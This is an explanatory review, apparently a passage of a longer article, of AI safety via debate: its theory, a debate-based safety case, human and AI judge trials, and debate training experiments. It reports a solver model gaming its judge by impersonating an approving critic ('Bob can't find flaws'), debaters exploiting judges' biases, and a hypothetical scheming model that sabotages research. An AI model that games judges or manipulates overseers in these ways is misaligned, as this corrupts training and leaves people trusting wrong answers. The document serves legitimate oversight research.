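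### Settling a 1,024-step calculation

Suppose Alice claims to know the final balance of an account after 1,024 entries, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can add two numbers but doesn't have time to add all the entries. Alice therefore states the balance after entry 512. Bob agrees with that figure, so the mistake must be in the second half. She states the balance after entry 768, which he disputes, so the mistake must be between entries 513 and 768.

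Each round halves the disputed stretch, from 1,024 entries to 512, then 256, until one is left after ten rounds. Alice and Bob now agree on the balance after entry 700 but not after entry 701. The judge reads entry 701, does one addition and declares a winner. If Alice was right all along, she wins because every step Bob could have disputed is correct. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 rounds.

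This protocol works only if each step has a single correct result. If the steps were coin tosses, Alice could claim 1,024 heads in a row, and no individual toss would look wrong. Irving and colleagues leave open how to debate such random processes.

Bob also has to know the correct balance at each midpoint, or he can't tell which half contains the mistake. That's easy with a ledger, because he can add up the entries himself. On harder questions, he may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong.

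### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debates between people had run into this problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody is publicly known to have found its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether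 it is prime. In the physics debates, they found no comparable way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater chooses a subclaim that would support the answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Repeating this produces many plausible claims, some of them probably false, that together support the wrong answer.

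Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. A dishonest critic of a sound argument could say the same. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, which removes most of the advantage of debate.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify conclusions backed by arguments far too long for anyone to write out. They had extended the theory beyond PSPACE with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. After the physics debates, they concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. This limits debate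 to MA, a complexity class similar to NP in which the checker may use random numbers.

This excludes a lot of expertise. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the other looks for a faulty step. The critic can find any flaw by checking the written steps one at a time. The paper proves that, where a suitable protocol exists, the debater defending the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even if its time to compute moves is limited.

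The drawback is length. A model that writes code, for example, would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). An ordinary recursive debate, which repeatedly breaks a claim into smaller ones, would cover only the few lines that the critic doubts.

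### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) states an answer and breaks it into subclaims. Bob (the estimator) says how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. In the final round Alice receives

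reward = a × (h − p)

where p is Bob's probability, h is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds use a similar rule, but compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. This penalises him if his estimates contradict each other.

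Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to guess. Over three rounds of ten subclaims each, he would find the flaw once in a thousand debates. In the newer kind, he can give each subclaim a probability of 90% and add that they can't all be true. If Alice says that 90% is too high, she gains 0.9 in the one case in ten where the subclaim is false and loses 0.1 in the other nine. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said "too low". She can gain on average only if she knows more about the subclaims than Bob's probabilities reflect.

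The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. It also proves that any dishonest prover loses on average to some estimator, even if her argument is unstable. That estimator needs computing power comparable to hers.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being overturned.

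The ledger is a much worse case because every entry has to be right. Each time Alice splits it in two, a 1% doubt about each half can become a 2% doubt about the whole, and the doubt can double like this in each of ten rounds. With ρ = 2, the theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. The estimator has to be accurate enough to detect such a small difference, and the computation this takes in the paper's bound grows with the square of 2,048, about 4 million. Checking all 1,024 entries would take less computation. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

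If every argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest prover can lose. The protocol then rejects the answer, which is safe but not useful. The protocol therefore protects against obfuscated arguments, but it can't verify every conclusion that has a long human-readable argument, which was the original hope. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

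### How much the judge has to read

Even a competent human judge has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of that time a debate needs by its Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly.

In one example, a calculation is made of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob means, Alice's output for it and the gate's two inputs. For 1,024 gates, that is 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 bits. In general, log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits are enough, so a million gates need about 23.

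The paper also proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling that length adds a constant number of bits.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't address obfuscated arguments. Counting bits is also a poor way to measure human effort, because checking one logic gate takes a moment, while an expert may need all day to decide whether a single claim about surgery is true.

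*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) count the questions a debate protocol puts to a human judge and look for protocols that need few. Both treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. They take the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so someone still has to show that a real judge's answers are right.

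### When the judge is wrong in predictable ways

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports experiments with human and AI judges, warns that advanced models may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, a failure called judge hacking. It cites work on judge hacking by Voudouris and colleagues (2026).

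Predictable errors are especially damaging in a recursive debate like the one over the ledger. Suppose the judge gets 1% of single steps wrong. If these errors are random, the verdict is wrong in 1% of debates. But if the judge always fails on the same steps, a ledger with 1,024 entries contains about ten of them. Alice can put her false addition at one of these, and Bob will lead the judge to it, explain the mistake and still lose. A dishonest Bob could dispute a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. Debaters can learn these strategies without planning them, because training reinforces whatever wins.

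Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. One remedy they suggested is a majority vote of several judges, which can work very well if the judges fail on different steps. Suppose each judge fails on an independently chosen random 1% of steps, and the dishonest debater knows which ones. With one judge, the ledger almost certainly contains a step the debater can exploit. With three judges, the chance that a majority fails on at least one step is 26%, and with five it is about 1%.

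A jury whose members share blind spots gives no such protection. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of AI judges on evaluation tasks. On one benchmark, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 among jurors based on Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 among those based on MiniMax models. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. People with different training and opinions might make a better jury, but they would still share any bias that nearly everyone has. For such cases, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al.) suggests letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

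### What a debate-based safety case has to show

Buhl and colleagues combine these ideas in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In their example, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model to do AI research. The model works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The concern is that the model might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results.

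The argument has four main claims: training has taught the model to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the model stays about as honest in use as it was in training, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors. The table breaks these claims down into the premises that need support.

| Premise | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Good play is possible with realistic computing power | Mathematical proof | Known proofs cover only some kinds of argument |
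| Training has found that way of playing | Empirical: further training brings little gain | Models may leave winning strategies untried |
| A debate gives the same result as examining every argument | Mathematical proof | Obfuscated arguments |
| Examining every argument would lead to the truth | Theory | Some knowledge is hard to turn into arguments |
| Small errors don't change the result | None yet | Many arguments may be unstable |
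| Human judges have little systematic bias | Empirical: trial debates | Results may not carry over to questions without known answers |
| The model that imitates the judges is accurate | Empirical: tests of its abilities | It might misrepresent them deliberately |
| The error rate stays low in use | Empirical: checks on continued debate training | Fails if a few errors could be disastrous |
| The company can tolerate the remaining errors | Partly empirical: security and limited access | The errors may be coordinated |

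A model might leave some winning strategies untried in training, such as certain good counterarguments, and training can't reinforce what the model never tries. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, reports promising results from training models by debate, but better results don't show that the models are trying all the winning strategies available to them.

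The protocol also has a gap, because a debater could define a term differently from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

A low error rate is reassuring only if no combination of errors could do serious damage. A model that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes 100 errors, and a scheming model could choose which actions to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible consequences, and limit what the model can access. They also plan to put the final research paper through several debates and use it only if it passes all of them.

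They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. It says alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a system after building it. That is less true of this sketch, which specifies how to train the model and where to use it before anyone has built it. But most of the table concerns whether the model's answers are correct, and a company could also be harmed by misusing a correct answer.

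## Do debates lead judges to the right answer?

The debate-based safety case calls for trial debates on questions with known answers. In most published trials, researchers have existing models debate without further training and count how often a judge picks the right answer. These trials test whether debate helps the judge, but not whether training models through debate makes them honest.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant therefore scores 50%. A tougher comparison is the judge's accuracy before hearing any arguments.

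### When the debaters can see more than the judge

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about the long texts in the QuALITY dataset.

Results improved when the debaters could use a text that the judge couldn't see. Michael and colleagues (2023) hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges hadn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Khan and colleagues (2024) got the same result with language models as debaters. Their judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were better at winning.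 Better consultants made judges less accurate because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, judges agree more often with a stronger consultant.

Part of debate's lead over consultancy came from a judge that was too easily persuaded. According to Michael, the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, a judge that accepted every right answer would also accept four-fifths of the wrong ones, so it could score at most 60%.

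When the text is hidden, the judge also learns something new from every genuine quotation, whereas someone supervising a superhuman model might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that part of the advantage came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge assess it.

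Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

### People who start with a mistaken belief

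In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments that the public knows little about. Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these answers to include roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs in each experiment.

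Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. In the debate conditions, they next read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in turns of up to 100 words. Then they chose again. Each person saw only one debate.

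| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). Of the 92 people in that group, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, which is to be expected if people tend to follow a consultant who is wrong half the time. Yet consultancy raised average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

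The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards the two groups scored 57.6% and 48.8%. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

The overall gain also depends on how many judges start with the wrong general belief. Debate raised accuracy among those judges from 20% to 44%, still worse than a coin toss, and among the others from 62% to 70%. If 90% of the judges had started with the right belief, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points instead of 16.

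It's unclear whether corrected beliefs carry over to related questions. People who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the original one. The researchers take this as a sign of transfer, but given their margin of error, the two groups could differ by more than 13 points in either direction, and 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

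The researchers also combined individual answers into 72 artificial three-person votes. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. As in majority-vote training, voting exaggerates whichever way the judges lean. The votes reuse answers from the other experiments, so they don't independently confirm that debate works. Live discussion after the debate left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%, but made them more confident.

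Judges' confidence still helped show which verdicts to trust. Across the pooled debate and discussion data, 61.3% of the verdicts after debate were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer collecting labels could discard the less confident verdicts.

### Claims on which people already have strong opinions

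*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and the judges could question them between turns. Each judge assessed several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

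| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Consensus view | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate improved judgments by about seven points, both for people with the consensus view and for those without it. The paper says debate helped the first group most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between their results after debate and after consultancy. It is larger than seven points because consultancy made this group worse. When a consultant argued against an answer they had got right, they abandoned it about 60% of the time. Hearing the other side in a debate protected them from this.

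Judges also gauged their own reliability better after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

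### AI judges that already know the answer

In the October 2026 experiments, AI models also judged the debates, and their accuracy improved less than that of the human judges. But the models' training data probably covered these topics, and the models were already right far more often before the debates.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
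| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not (p = .068). GPT-5.2 improved more than people did in relative terms, with its errors falling by 37% and theirs by 28%.

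A judge's starting accuracy matters because debate can both correct wrong answers and overturn right ones:

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × m

Here a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, c is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and m is the share of right answers that it overturns. Among the 92 people, debate corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) and overturned 4 of 38 right ones (10.5%). With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, it corrected 5 of 28 wrong answers (18%) and overturned 17 of 162 right ones (10.5%). Claude abandoned right answers at the same rate as people did, but a much larger share of its answers were right before the debate.

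If a judge who started at 85% accuracy changed their mind at the same rates as the human participants, debate would lower their accuracy by nearly 4 points. At those rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 77%. Differences in starting accuracy could therefore explain much of the contrast in the paper's title. Claude also corrected a smaller share of its errors than the humans did, but 28 errors are too few to establish a difference, and a well-informed judge's mistakes may be harder to correct than a layperson's guesses.

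The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by telling each model to hold a right or wrong general belief. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's to 60.9%, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. But a model told to hold a belief does not necessarily hold it. The prompt told models to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the results partly show how each model balanced the two instructions.

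Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

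This doesn't show that people are better judges than models. A fairer test would give AI judges questions about events after their training data ends, or give people questions on which they already score 85%.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and hid only the correct answer from the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

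The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it believes is false.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate added to the judge's macro-F1.

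| Debaters → judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

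With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge, even though the debater was better at solving the problems. The judges in those pairings also checked the work themselves less often. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. When it didn't check, it mostly summarised the two sides' arguments.

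Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The rule is also based on only five pairings, so it is a hypothesis that needs testing on others. A developer needs problems with known answers to check whether the critic beats the judge.

Where debate worked, judges approved fewer wrong solutions (a drop of 7 to 10 points) and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In training, approving a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

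Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairings that benefited. The method that worked was therefore closer to CriticGPT's code reviews than to the long exchanges that debate theory relies on. These tasks may not need more rounds because a single counterexample can show that a program is wrong, but finding one hidden flaw in a long argument might.

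The critic's freedom to agree also matters. If the critic is honest and usually right, a judge can do well just by copying its opinion, and in the pairings that benefited, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own. When an experimenter assigns the two sides, the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. This may be partly why Claude Sonnet 4 did not gain from either side's arguments in the October 2026 experiments, although it may also have been too close in ability to the debaters.

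The idea of a usable advantage fits the earlier results reasonably well. When debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, they always know something the judge doesn't. In the supersonic aircraft debate, one side could tell participants that Concorde entered service in 1976, which someone who doubted that such aircraft existed presumably didn't know. AI judges that already knew such facts had less to learn from hearing them.

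### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let either side of a debate concede. They start with questions on which two models disagree and one is right. In each round, the models look for the specific premise or step they disagree on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge sees the whole exchange. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate.

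Most of this improvement could come from the models rather than the judge. Suppose both models end up with the right answer in 40% of cases, both with the wrong one in 15%, and they still disagree in 45%. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise tosses a coin would be right in 40% + 22.5% = 62.5% of cases. The same judge would score 50% in standard debate, where neither side can concede. Jiang and colleagues likewise find in their theoretical analysis that the judge's ability matters little when the models usually reach agreement.

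The method is useful if the models are trying to find the truth, as the researchers assume. But two models with the same bias could agree on the same wrong answer, and a weak judge would almost always accept it. Debate assigns opposing sides to prevent this. The method is more accurate, but it gives up the protection that made debate attractive for untrusted models.

### Persuasive arguments for the wrong side

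Debate is supposed to favour the truth because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested part of this claim on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They first recorded which side each of four models favoured, then had the models argue both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when they argued for the side they favoured.

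This apparent advantage for honesty could instead come from the judge's own opinions. The judge tended to choose the same side of a dilemma whoever argued for it, in about 85% of repeated debates on average. If its opinions resembled the debaters', they would win more often with their own views even if they argued both sides equally well. Another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' opinions, rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters could choose a side, they also often abandoned their own opinion to suit a description of the judge. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether any of this made judges less accurate.

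*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, tested debate on detective stories with known culprits. Two models accused different suspects, and 369 people who hadn't read the stories each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a specific weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, added technical jargon or logical fallacies, or repeated early information to anchor the judge's view.

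These changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect was similar for all four techniques, but none was statistically significant by itself. The average may overstate the usual effect of such rewriting, because the researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

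People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The paper attributes this to speaking order. But it used only four stories, and the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to solve. Carro and colleagues found the opposite preference in their AI judge, which favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing when debaters took turns. If both sides write at the same time, researchers can show their arguments in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did with pairs of summaries.

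Noticing the manipulation seemed to help participants resist it. Only 30% could say afterwards which side had used it, and they had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who based their explanation on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been more careful readers, so testing whether a focus on physical evidence helps would require an experiment that assigns some judges to use it.

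## Does training models by debate improve them?

Trial debates show how well a judge evaluates the arguments models currently produce, but training changes those arguments. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that always persuades the judge, while other answers win half the time. In a trial of 100 debates, the phrase would appear about once and hardly affect the result. But if each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to how often they win, the odds that an answer contains the phrase double every round, and after ten rounds 91% of answers contain it.

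Success in debate training also differs from success in trials, which measure how often the judge is right. Training is meant to improve the model's opening answers, which are all that people use afterwards.

### Early attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's argument, and received a higher reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge also learned from the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the arguments were useful. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

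Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to win debates against itself, using a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had first fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, because the original agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. However, most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge read a consultant's arguments for both answers side by side, so the debaters' replies to each other may have added little.

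In both experiments, one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so the results can't show whether debate training makes a model answer correctly more often.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, tests this directly. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated and which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in a comparison run with RLVR.

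One model plays both solver and critic. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight verdicts from the judge. The solver's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

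To learn from these rewards, the model has to try alternatives. In about half of each training batch, it writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets one critique. In the other half, it writes several critiques of the same solution. Training makes the higher-reward solutions and critiques more likely, and both kinds of update are applied to the same network.

The RLAIF comparison works the same way but without a critic. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

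| Method | What determines the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Answer key | 77.3% |

The paper reports a PGR of 45% for debate:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The performance gap recovered (PGR) here uses the RLAIF result as its lower reference, whereas weak-to-strong experiments usually use the weak supervisor's own score. The judge solved 66.7% of these problems. If that score were the lower reference, debate would have a PGR of 0.76 and RLAIF would already have 0.56.

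Debate's two-point lead is small. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also ran RLVR only once.

They consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Accuracy under debate stayed near its peak for the rest of the run, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

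Part of this stability could come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. The solver therefore changed less per step and had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none used the lower learning rate. A baseline run that did would show how much of the difference is due to the critic.

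### How the solver fooled the judge

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the corresponding numbers for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

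Suppose 73 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of them and 8 of the wrong ones is right 84% of the time and has an MCC of 0.59. If the solver's tricks lead it to accept 72 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, it is still right 75% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.22. Accuracy understates the decline because most of the answers are correct, so even a judge that accepts nearly all of them is usually right.

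The judge's MCC declined steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate. In the RLAIF runs, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The solver also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

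In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, so it counted only which of letters 1 to 7 were left and got 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders in total. The solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, but he took no part in this run. The judge called the reasoning sound, although it described letter 9 as typed last and the solution had it typed first.

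Tricks like this seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. With an answer key, the model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, a gap that was smaller with a judge. This difference between the answer key and the judge grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. They suggest that the same trick can work on any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some.

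Adding a critic stopped the impersonation, but the solver still took unjustified shortcuts. In one debate, it minimised an expression using a value the variables couldn't take. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solver.

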